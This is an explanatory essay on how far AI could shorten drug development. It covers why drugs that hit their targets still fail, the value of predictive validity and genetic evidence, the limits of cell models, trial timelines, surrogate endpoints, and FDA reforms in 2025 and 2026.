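AI is much better at predicting whether a molecule will bind to a protein than whether that binding will help a patient. The outcome of most Phase 2 trials depends on whether it does help. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review of genetics in drug discovery, attributes about half of all drug failures to lack of efficacy and a quarter to safety. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that lack of efficacy accounted for 57% of AstraZeneca's project closures in Phase 2a and 88% in Phase 2b between 2005 and 2010. Every drug that enters human trials has already shown some benefit in a laboratory or animal model of the disease.

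### Why a drug that hits its target can fail

Alzheimer's disease has produced some of the clearest examples of drugs that act on their target as intended but don't help patients. Patients' brains contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta, and for decades many researchers have believed that its build-up starts the disease. Merck's pill verubecestat blocks BACE1, the enzyme that makes the first of the two cuts that release the fragment from a larger protein. In a trial of nearly 2,000 patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's, the drug lowered amyloid-beta in the spinal fluid by 63% to 81%. But the patients' memory and daily functioning declined as fast as on the placebo, and Merck stopped the trial in 2017.

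The drug had hit its target, so even a perfect model of binding would not have predicted the failure. One explanation is that amyloid-beta does not drive the disease at that stage. Plaques start to form up to 20 years before symptoms, and by the time of diagnosis other damage may continue without them.

Animal tests could not settle this beforehand, because mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's. Researchers give them mutated human genes that cause plaques, but most of these mice lose few brain cells, so a drug that reduces the plaques can look like a cure. The problem extends well beyond Alzheimer's. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomised trials in people. It reports no evidence that animal results for stroke carry over to people.

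Patients also differ from one another. In the Phase 3 trials of bapineuzumab, an antibody against amyloid-beta, more than a third of the scanned participants without APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, had no amyloid build-up in the brain. They could hardly benefit from a drug that removes it.

Later trials used scans or spinal fluid tests to select patients. Lecanemab, an antibody that clears existing plaques, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in people with early Alzheimer's, and the FDA fully approved it in 2023. So amyloid-beta does contribute to the disease, but a useful prediction would have to account for which drug patients take, how early they take it and whether they have plaques, because the benefit depends on all three.

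### What a better test is worth

A company usually has many candidate drugs and must pick a few to test in people. It can choose better by testing more molecules or by using tests that better predict how they will do in patients. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a mathematical model to compare the two approaches.

They were trying to explain why the cost of research per new drug, after inflation, rose almost 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 even though research tools became much faster. Chemists in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as in the early 1980s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

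In their model, each candidate has a test score and a true quality, which is how well it would work in people. Predictive validity, written ρ, is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 1 the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at ρ = 0 it is useless. They found that raising ρ by 0.1 could offset a 10-fold, or even a 100-fold, reduction in the number of candidates tested.

A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and the company picks the candidate with the highest score. On average:

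true quality of the pick = ρ × its test score

Scores and true quality are both measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, and ρ is the correlation between them. The best of 1,000 candidates typically scores 3.24, so at ρ = 0.4 its true quality averages 0.4 × 3.24 = 1.30. Testing 10,000 candidates raises the top score only to 3.85 and the average true quality to 1.54. Raising ρ to 0.5 while still testing 1,000 candidates improves true quality more, to 1.62.

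Now suppose that only the best 1% of candidates would succeed in people. The chance that the company has picked one of them is:

| Predictive validity (ρ) | 1,000 tested | 10,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 49% | 65% |

In this example, raising ρ by 0.1 helps slightly more than testing ten times as many candidates, and raising it by 0.2 helps more than testing a hundred times as many. Testing more candidates still helps, especially when the test is good.

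The percentages depend on the assumptions, and companies rarely know the ρ of their own tests. Scannell and Bosley note that many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 in ρ too small to notice. They also show that adding a second test can make decisions worse if its results mostly match the first test's and are poor predictors of what happens in patients. Several AI models trained on the same cell experiments could have this problem, because their agreement would come from the shared data.

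The two researchers suggest that the best disease models fall out of use. A model that predicts well leads to good drugs, after which companies have less reason to work on that disease. The diseases that remain, including Alzheimer's, are the ones with poor models. If correct, this hypothesis would explain why faster tools have not made new drugs cheaper.

### Evidence from human genetics

Companies can already use human genetics to choose better targets without experiments on mice. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active, much as a drug would. If these people get a disease more or less often than others, the protein probably affects that disease in humans.

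In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) measured how much more often drugs succeed when genetic evidence supports them. They checked 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease against known links between genes and diseases or traits, then compared how often pairs with and without genetic support went from Phase 1 to the market. Pairs with support were 2.6 times as likely to get there, or 3.7 times as likely when the support came from a catalogue of mostly single-gene disorders. In most areas of medicine, the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, as one would expect if genetics predicts efficacy.

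Only 4.8% of the pairs now in trials have genetic support. If the average success rate is Chancellor's 6.7%, a ratio of 2.6 implies that drugs for supported targets would succeed only about 16% of the time, compared with 6% for the rest.

The figure comes from past drug programmes, and researchers discovered most of the genetic links after those programmes had begun. That removes one source of bias, because companies could not have favoured a target because of evidence they didn't have. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, discussing two earlier studies with the same design, warned that the gain for programmes chosen on genetic grounds remains unclear. One of those studies, King, Davis and Degner's *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (2019), partly addressed this by finding that genetic evidence also predicted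 later successes for single-gene disorders.

Genetics can identify a protein that matters in a disease without showing when it is too late to act on it, as happened with Merck's Alzheimer's drug verubecestat. A rare variant found in Iceland reduces cutting by BACE1, the enzyme the drug blocks, and protects carriers against Alzheimer's, which strongly supports the idea behind the drug. But the carriers have had less amyloid-beta all their lives, while Merck's patients started treatment after they had become ill.

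Drugmakers could use this evidence much more. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested in people only 1.1% of the genetically supported links between a gene and a disease. Shaywitz reports figures from Daphne Koller, who heads the AI drug company insitro, showing that 37 popular targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline. AI could help companies work through the untested links, though many may involve proteins that are hard to reach with a drug. Companies that started from a genetic discovery have taken an average of 13 years to begin the first human trial, and much of that time goes on the kind of work that AI is speeding up.

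### Is the limit data or intelligence?

Sceptics argue that cleverer AI won't predict drug effects well because the necessary facts about the body are missing. Narasimhan expressed this view with his loose figure of 5%. In the same interview, he said that he and the AI industry disagree about how long it will take to fill the gap, according to *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026). קאהאן reports that Narasimhan still hopes AI will raise the success rate of drugs entering human trials from 8% to 12%.

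Existing data are hard to combine. Two laboratories can run what looks like the same experiment, on the same type of cell at the same dose, and get different results because of a detail that neither recorded. Shaywitz warns that pooling such results can mislead. He also cites Koller's point that a huge data set may cover very little biology. Tahoe-100M, a public collection released in 2025, for example, has measurements from 100 million cells, but they come from 50 cancer cell lines and about 1,100 drug treatments. That is about 55,000 combinations, with an average of about 1,800 cells each. The collection includes no healthy cells or patients.

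*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) makes the fullest case that a lack of intelligence is not what holds medicine back. Emilia Javorsky trained as a doctor and works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. She argues that AI does best where the rules are complete, as in chess, or where data are plentiful and feedback is quick, and that medicine meets neither condition. She adds that the world already has more brilliant scientists than it uses, and that medical knowledge was by some estimates doubling every 73 days by 2020, without a matching rise in cures. When her father fell ill with oesophageal cancer in 2011, the five-year survival rate she found was 20%, and fourteen years later it was 21.9%.

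Her evidence does not fully support her conclusion. Oesophageal cancer is unusually hard to treat, and she plays down the roughly 2% annual fall in cancer death rates that Amodei relies on. The large number of papers also does not show that intelligence is plentiful. If nobody can read them all, a machine that can might find connections that people have missed. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of the essay but thinks it underrates what better algorithms could do. He argues, for example, that some drugs may fail in trials because they help only some patients, and that better software might identify those patients.

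AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) summarises her strongest point, that AI cannot analyse patient data that nobody collected. Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded cancer programme, took a similar position in Fortune (2025). He thought that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

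Optimists reply that AI can design and run the experiments that would supply the missing data, as Amodei's "virtual biologist" is meant to do. This argument is reasonable because researchers can't measure everything. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there are about 200 million ways to switch off two at once, even in a single type of cell. Choosing the few thousand most informative experiments takes intelligence, and choosing better reduces the amount of data researchers need. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, expects that predicting how human cells respond to any disease-causing disturbance would greatly speed up the search for good targets.

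The reply works better for some kinds of data than for others. An experiment on cells takes days or weeks, and AI can plan thousands of them. Data on whether a treatment slows Alzheimer's take years to collect, even in a well-designed study. Transformer points out that AI might avoid the wait by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts a patient's outcome years later, but to learn which signs are reliable, it first needs records of patients whose outcomes are already known.

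In the table above, faster cell experiments move a company to the right, towards more candidates tested. To move down, towards a higher ρ, it must find out which cell measurements predict what happens to patients. AI could quickly extract useful evidence on this from some old trials, but for diseases with few successful drugs, most of the evidence would have to come from new trials.

Money is also part of the problem. A company can patent a new molecule, but a better way of testing Alzheimer's drugs would also help its competitors. Shaywitz suggests that public funders and disease charities may have to pay for such work.

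### Models of cells

Computer models of cells offer a direct test of the argument. Researchers train these "foundation models" on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, then use them to predict how the activity of thousands of genes will change if they switch one gene on or off, or add a drug.

The newsletter Diving into Genetics and Genomics reports that simple linear formulas matched five foundation models in a 2025 benchmark in *Nature Methods*. In one of the tests, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders used leukaemia cells in which earlier researchers had increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single-gene changes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of changing the other 62 pairs.

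The simplest serious alternative to the foundation models was to add the effects of changing each gene alone. If turning up gene A raises some other gene's activity by 2 units and turning up gene B raises it by 1, the formula predicts an increase of 3 for both together. All the foundation models had larger errors than this sum, which by design leaves out interactions between genes. In further tests, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that had not been changed in their training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that every change has the average effect.

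Anshul Kundaje, a Stanford researcher, says such models do a fancy form of lookup, finding the most similar case in networks of knowledge that biologists have already built.

In the benchmark, training on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little, but training on other experiments in which researchers had changed genes helped more. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model called State in June 2025. It trained State on more than 100 million cells that researchers had treated with drugs or altered genetically, many of them from Tahoe-100M. Arc reported that State beat the simple baselines.

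Both sides can find support in this. The sceptics were right that the first models lacked suitable data, and more computing power did not make up for it. But people produced the missing data within a few years, and the optimists expect AI to do such work faster. These tests measure only how well models predict gene activity in a dish, and predicting whether a drug will help patients is a harder step that remains. REC-994, for example, made diseased cells look healthier but then showed no clear benefit in patients.

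### Forecasting patients and trials

Other software predicts the result in people directly, without modeling the cell. Here too, the accuracy to beat is higher than it may seem. At Chancellor's rate, 72% of candidates fail in Phase 2, so a program that always predicted failure would be 72% accurate but useless, because it would never pick a drug worth testing.

A better measure is the AUROC, the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Insilico, the developer of rentosertib, reported in 2023 that its forecasting software inClinico had scored 0.88 at predicting which drugs would move from Phase 2 to Phase 3. It also published forecasts for several trials before they ended, and 79% of those that could be checked were right. That is only a little above 72%, and there were too few trials to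 rule out luck.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a program can predict a drug's biological effects. Success rates vary about fourfold between diseases, so a program could score well by learning that blood disorder drugs do better than cancer drugs. This would help an investor but not a company choosing between two Alzheimer's drugs. Companies also decide whether to move a drug to Phase 3 partly for business reasons. Language models may have been trained on the results of old trials, so the fair test for them is a forecast published before a trial reports its results.

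Predicting how individual patients will respond is harder still, mainly because few suitable records exist. *The Patient Puzzle*, by Turbine, a company that sells computer simulations of cells, describes a search of the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. Only about 800 cases recorded the tumour's molecular profile before treatment, the treatment and the outcome. A simple linear regression did surprisingly well on these cases, so Turbine cautions against being impressed by a claim of 70% accuracy.

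One possible way to improve predictions is to grow a piece of a patient's tumour in a mouse and treat the mouse. Turbine's *The Patient Prediction Puzzle* reports that these tumours predicted the patient's response better than clinical information did, but tumours from other people with the same type of cancer did not help. The result is preliminary and based on 23 patients, but it fits the view that differences between patients cause some of the failures.

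Prediction software could be valuable even if it were imperfect. Suppose it identified half of the drugs that would fail Phase 2 and never rejected one that would pass. Companies would then test only 64 of every 100 candidates, and 28 would still pass, so the pass rate would rise from 28% to 44%. If nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise by a little more than half, about what Narasimhan hopes for. The number of successful drugs would stay at 28 unless companies used the money they saved to test better candidates.

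## Can human trials and approval be made much shorter?

Companies and regulators could probably cut a few years from human testing by reducing paperwork, recruiting faster and closing the gaps between trials. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting to see what happens to patients, and that wait gets shorter only if drugs work much better or researchers accept earlier signs that they work.

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average durations for 2011 to 2020 of 2.3 years for Phase 1, 3.6 for Phase 2, 3.3 for Phase 3 and 1.3 for the regulatory process. Patients may take the drug for only a small part of that time, such as 12 weeks in rentosertib's Phase 2a trial.

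### Where the years go

Delays begin before the first volunteer takes the drug. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US health department (HHS), reports that an average of 380 days pass between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its application to start human trials. HHS blames this partly on unclear rules, which lead companies to collect data they don't yet need. After a company applies, the FDA has 30 days to object, but ethics reviews and contracts can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols.

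Large trials repeat much of this work at every hospital. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* (Goyal, Schibler and colleagues, 2021) examined the delays in nine big heart trials. Hospitals took a median of 255 days to enrol their first patient after receiving the final trial plan. The fastest tenth took 106 days. Hospitals that relied on a central ethics board took 199 days and those with a local board took 287, although hospitals that chose a central board may have been better organised anyway. The trials began between 2004 and 2012, but HHS still cites set-up times of well over 160 days, compared with a recommended 90.

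Finding patients takes longer still. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer. A drug that went through three such trials in a row would spend about four years on enrolment alone.

Gaps between trials also added 17 months to a typical programme in 2024, down from 32 in 2022, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025).

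Companies also need time to close a trial after the last patient's last visit. This took them a mean of 9.6 months at one French children's research centre, according to *Analysis of Paediatric Clinical Trial Characteristics and Activity Over 23 Years*. Closing a trial includes administrative work, so the results may have been ready sooner.

| Part of the process | Measured time | Could AI shorten it? |
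|---|---|---|
| Preparing the first application | 380 days on average | Yes, by drafting documents and finding missing data |
| Setting up a hospital | 255 days to the first patient (older heart trials) | Partly, but people must still agree on contracts |
| Enrolling patients | 16.3 months per trial | Partly, by finding people who qualify |
| Waiting for results in patients | 12 weeks for rentosertib's Phase 2a, 3 to 5 years for osteoporosis | Only indirectly, through stronger drugs or better endpoints |
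| Closing the trial | 9.6 months at one centre | Yes, much of it is checking and writing |
| Gaps between trials | 17 months per programme | Partly, though companies also need time to raise money |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Partly, but reviewers must still judge the evidence |

These times overlap and come from different sets of trials, so they don't add up to the length of a programme.

China completes the administrative steps faster than the United States, but its new drugs still take years to reach the market. Phase 1 can take up to two years in the United States but about nine months in China, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026). *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* reports that the innovative drugs China approved in 2023 had taken an average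 of 7.2 years to get from permission for the first trial to the market.

### What AI can do in a trial

AI's largest opportunity is in enrolment. Every trial has requirements for patients, such as age, stage of disease and past treatments. Software can compare these requirements with a hospital's medical records and show doctors which patients may qualify. HHS notes that companies write the requirements as ordinary text, which older software can't match to records automatically, and wants them in a standard digital form. Language models can read ordinary text, so they may work without the new standard.

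HHS cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, though more than 70% were willing to take part. Finding these patients is only part of the problem. Doctors often aren't paid for the time it takes to refer someone, many patients live far from a trial, and some could lose government benefits if they accept payment for taking part.

AI could also help companies write better trial plans. Changing a plan during a trial is expensive, and another study that HHS cites found that 45% of such changes were at least partly avoidable. A model trained on thousands of old plans might flag an eligibility condition that would exclude nearly everyone, or a schedule of hospital visits that was too demanding.

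O'Dwyer thinks AI may be most valuable for coordinating whole programmes, so that a company prepares the next trial while the current one is finishing. He gives no figure for the time saved, and IQVIA sells trial services. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that he feared AI would handle statistics and documents but not "the big stuff", such as negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling their patients.

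### How many patients a heart trial needs

Even a perfectly organised trial has to run until enough patients have had the outcome it measures. Suppose a company wants to show that a drug prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, and 3% of the placebo group have one of these events each year. The company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. A standard formula gives the number of events it needs:

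events = 4 × (1.960 + 1.282)² ÷ (ln HR)²

The numbers 1.960 and 1.282 are the bell-curve values for the 5% risk and the 90% chance. HR, the hazard ratio, is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a drug that reduces events by 20%, HR is 0.8 and the trial needs about 844 events.

Patients on this drug would have events at a rate of 2.4% a year, so the average for the two groups is 2.7%. Collecting 844 events therefore takes 844 ÷ 0.027, or about 31,300 patient-years. The company could follow about 10,400 patients for three years each. A stronger drug needs far less:

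| Reduction in events | Events needed | Patients, if each is followed for 3 years | Follow-up, if 10,400 patients enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 10,400 | 3 years |
| 40% | 161 | 2,200 | 8 months |
| 60% | 50 | 800 | 3 months |

A trial of a drug three times as effective needs about one thirteenth as many patients. This supports Amodei's argument that much better drugs would get through trials faster, and it applies to diseases in which researchers have to wait for clinical events to occur.

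The calculation assumes that no one drops out and that the drug works as well on the first day as it does later. The benefit of many heart drugs grows over years, because they slow the build-up of fat in the arteries. A three-month trial of such a drug could miss most of its effect, however many patients took part.

Safety requirements also limit how small and short trials can be. International guidelines on drugs for long-term use generally call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including at least 100 for a year. A trial of 800 patients could show that the 60% drug works, but only 400 of them would take it, so the company would still need safety data from many more people.

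Few heart drugs come close to a 60% reduction. Statins typically prevent about a quarter of such events. Most patients in a new trial would already be taking statins, so the new drug would have to prevent 60% of the events that still occur despite good treatment.

### When an early sign misleads

Surrogate endpoints can save more time than any improvement in paperwork. A heart trial that measured cholesterol could finish in months. The FDA often grants accelerated approval on the basis of a surrogate. Drugs that win this approval complete clinical development about three years faster, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

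The lung cancer drug adagrasib went from its first trial to an application for approval in 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. Researchers could see within weeks whether tumours were shrinking, and tested the drug in patients whose tumours had the mutation it targets. The company then had to confirm the benefit in a larger trial.

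A drug can also improve a surrogate while increasing deaths. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

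The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, but more than doubled the death rate because they could also trigger dangerous heart rhythms. A larger trial using the same surrogate would not have revealed this danger, and would have made researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

To trust a surrogate, researchers need trials in which drugs changed both the early measurement and the final outcome. They have this evidence for cholesterol and for the amount of HIV in the blood. The evidence is mixed for amyloid-beta in Alzheimer's, as the trials of verubecestat and lecanemab showed.

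### Trials that change as results arrive

An adaptive trial can be changed as results come in, following rules written in advance. Researchers may drop a dose that isn't working, add a new drug, or stop early if the benefit is clear. Several drugs can share one placebo group and one set of hospitals, which avoids setting up a new trial for each.

Britain's RECOVERY trial used this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic. It tested several treatments at once, randomly assigning hospital patients among them, and later added others, including baricitinib. Less than three months after the first patient enrolled, it showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. But RECOVERY was fast partly because patients were plentiful and its main outcome was death within 28 days. A trial of an Alzheimer's prevention drug would still take years with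 the same design.

Checking a trial's data repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. A useless drug tested once at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If researchers check five times as the data accumulate and stop at the first positive result, the chance is about 14%. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each early check. Trials that stop early still tend to overestimate the benefit, because they often stop when chance has made the results look better. They also provide less information about long-term harm.

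### Comparison patients from a computer

Researchers can also use AI to predict how each patient would have done without the drug. In the most ambitious version, these predictions replace the placebo group, which cuts the number of patients needed by at least half.

These predictions can mislead because they come from patients treated in the past. Suppose the model was trained on people who had heart events at a rate of 3% a year, but better routine care has since lowered the rate to 2.4%. A drug that did nothing would then appear to prevent 20% of events. Random assignment avoids this error because both groups receive today's care.

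A safer version keeps a real placebo group and uses the predictions to adjust for some of the differences between patients. For an outcome such as a memory score, the fraction by which this reduces the number of patients needed is roughly the square of the correlation between prediction and result, so a correlation of 0.5 means about 25% fewer patients. If the model predicts poorly, the reduction is smaller, but the trial is still a fair test. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022.

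### Overlapping the phases

Drug companies could overlap trial phases as COVID-19 vaccine makers did, starting a large trial while still analysing a small one. However, most drug companies would lose money by doing this.

At Chancellor's rates, 28 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 2 pass it. If companies began Phase 3 for all 100 without waiting for the Phase 2 results, they would start 72 large trials of drugs they would otherwise have dropped. They could stop those trials when the results arrived, but by then they would have paid to prepare hospitals for the trials and exposed more patients to drugs that were unsafe or didn't work. During the pandemic, governments took on much of the financial risk because each month of delay meant so many more deaths.

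Overlapping trial phases makes more sense for drugs that are likely to succeed. If AI could reliably raise the Phase 2 pass rate, companies that started Phase 3 before Phase 2 ended would waste fewer trials.

### Treatments made for one patient

Some rare genetic diseases allow researchers to design a treatment for a single patient. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ, who had a faulty gene that kept his liver from clearing ammonia from his blood. Researchers designed a gene-editing treatment for his mutation, and he received it about six months after they began. He could then eat more protein and take less medicine, though his doctors did not call him cured.

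A conventional trial is impossible when a treatment suits only one person. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the draft guidance that the FDA issued for such cases on 23 February 2026. The argument for approval is based on knowing what causes the disease, showing that the treatment corrects that cause, and comparing the patient's progress with the usual course of the illness.

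The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns that such treatments may have limited safety data when they are approved. With only one or a few patients, doctors also can't easily tell a modest benefit from the natural fluctuations of an illness.

This approach could help with many of the thousands of single-gene diseases, but it is poorly suited to the four groups of illness in Amodei's video. Most cases of Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness have no single mutation to correct. Intismeran, the cancer vaccine, is also made for each patient, but Merck and Moderna could test it in an ordinary randomised trial because they were testing a single method of making the vaccines.

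### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the FDA announced priority vouchers intended to shorten its review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two months. That could save most of a year, but only in the review at the end of the process.

A larger change came in February 2026, when FDA commissioner Marty Makary and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, wrote that the agency would by default require one main trial instead of two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), they noted that the law had allowed this since 1997 if other evidence confirmed the result. That evidence can include animal studies, data on similar drugs or an understanding of how the drug works. The FDA has since revised its draft guidance to explain when one trial may be enough.

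On 28 April, the FDA announced two trials in which it receives results as they come in, instead of waiting for the company to analyse and submit them. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reports that one tests an AstraZeneca drug for lymphoma and the other an Amgen drug for small-cell lung cancer. The FDA also proposed a wider pilot of AI in early trials. Jeremy Walsh, its chief AI officer, asked, "Can we make a decision based on less information?", according to RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the pilot's aims and governance.

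The pilot that made news on 16 September, a day after the FDA (2026) announced its final design, covers the period before the first human trial. Companies work with outside research institutions, such as university hospitals, to prepare their applications. The FDA reviews each part of an application when it is ready, so that the company can fix problems before the formal 30-day review. The FDA still makes the final decision. The pilot also tests whether hospitals can do ethics reviews and other preparation at the same time. Companies had until 30 October to apply, so it is too early for results.

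On 14 October the FDA added a plan to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases, with more flexible reviews (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

| Date | Change | Part of the process affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Vouchers for review in one to two months | Review |
| December 2025 | Draft guidance to reduce animal tests of antibody drugs | Before human trials |
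| February 2026 | One main trial as the default | Phase 3 |
| February 2026 | Draft guidance on treatments for individual patients | The whole path, for some rare diseases |
| April 2026 | Two trials reporting to the FDA in real time | Trials and review |
| September 2026 | Pilot for faster first applications | Before human trials |
| October 2026 | Plan for more flexible rare-disease reviews | Review |

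HHS estimates that its overall plan could halve the time trials take in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). The measures so far fall short of that. The FDA expects changes at the earliest stage to save 6 to 12 months, which is 5% to 10% of a ten-year programme. It is also considering a rule requiring trials at several hospitals to use a single ethics board. In the heart trials that Goyal and colleagues studied, hospitals with a central board started 88 days sooner.

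The FDA's leadership has also changed. Makary resigned in May. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective 4 December, and the government named Sara Brenner to replace him, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. A company starting a large trial today needs to know what evidence the FDA will accept several years from now, but much of the new policy is still in draft.

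### Is one trial enough?

Critics of the one-trial default worry that more useless drugs will reach patients. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter Phase 3 and half of them work. Each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing one that doesn't. With one trial, 450 good drugs and about 13 useless ones pass. With two, 405 good drugs and probably no useless ones pass. The second trial keeps out about 13 useless drugs but also rejects 45 good ones, unless their makers can afford to run another trial.

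The balance changes if most of the drugs don't work. If only 100 of the 1,000 did, requiring only one trial would let through 90 good drugs and about 23 useless ones, so a fifth of the approved drugs would do nothing. This matters if AI produces many candidates that are no better than today's. Confirmatory evidence should catch some of the useless ones, but most drugs that fail in Phase 2 already had supportive animal results and a plausible mechanism.

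According to AJMC, the change mainly affects common diseases, because the FDA was already more likely to approve cancer and rare-disease drugs based on one trial. Millions of people may take a drug for high cholesterol or diabetes, and one expert told BioSpace that even a large trial might not reveal all the benefits and risks of such a drug (*FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). Prasad and Makary kept the option of requiring two trials in some cases, including when a trial measures a surrogate outcome. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects that they predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

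The policy may save less time than it seems to. Companies often run their two Phase 3 trials at the same time, so dropping one saves money and means fewer patients have to take part, but it doesn't make the other finish any sooner.

### Reform, better drugs or both?

Some people in the industry think rules and data limit progress more than AI does. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, a biotech investment firm, told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs regulatory reform to move faster, and more data for models of biology. Noam Solomon, who runs the data company Immunai, told Calcalist that Anthropic is working on the easier problem, and that more candidates will make it harder to decide which ones deserve a trial. His company sells a solution to that problem, but his point is sound, because hospitals that already take over a year to fill a trial would have to compete for patients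 across many more trials.

Others think that reform alone will disappoint. A badly designed trial still gives a poor answer when it runs faster. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, which uses AI to plan trials, said that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success" (Bilodeau, 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*).

The two kinds of improvement complement each other. Reform shortens the preparation for every trial, including those of weak drugs. A much stronger drug shortens the wait for results, but its trials still have to get through contracts and ethics reviews. Narasimhan's forecast assumes some of both. He expects AI to reduce the average development time from 12 years to eight within a decade, Kahan reports, and says it can already take up to two years off the stage before human trials. That leaves at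 least two years to save elsewhere. He thinks a much larger gain would require regulators to accept that AI can predict results in people, and they would first need to see it correctly predict the results of real trials.

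## How much sooner would patients benefit if research became much faster?

If AI made all the work before human trials ten times as fast and changed nothing else, new medicines would reach patients about three and a half years sooner. The gain is small because testing the drug in people takes up most of the development time.

In mathematics and software, a machine can often check an AI's answer within hours. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

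AI research is speeding up too. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

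Researchers have to give an Alzheimer's drug to patients and wait months or years to see whether it slows the disease, because no computer can yet check this.

### Twelve years, or eight?

Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, gave the Financial Times the figures for a simple calculation. A new drug takes 12 years on average, and about four of those come before human trials. The 12 years run from the start of research and development to approval, according to 自由時報's *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026). If AI makes the work before human trials *s* times as fast, then:

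total time = 4 ÷ s + 8 years

| Speed of work before human trials | Years before trials | Years from first trial to approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 times | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| Instant | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Doubling the speed of research saves two years, and any further speedup can save at most two more. Some companies may already be close to doubling their speed. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that top scientists at some of the largest drugmakers say AI has cut the time it takes to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by as much as half.

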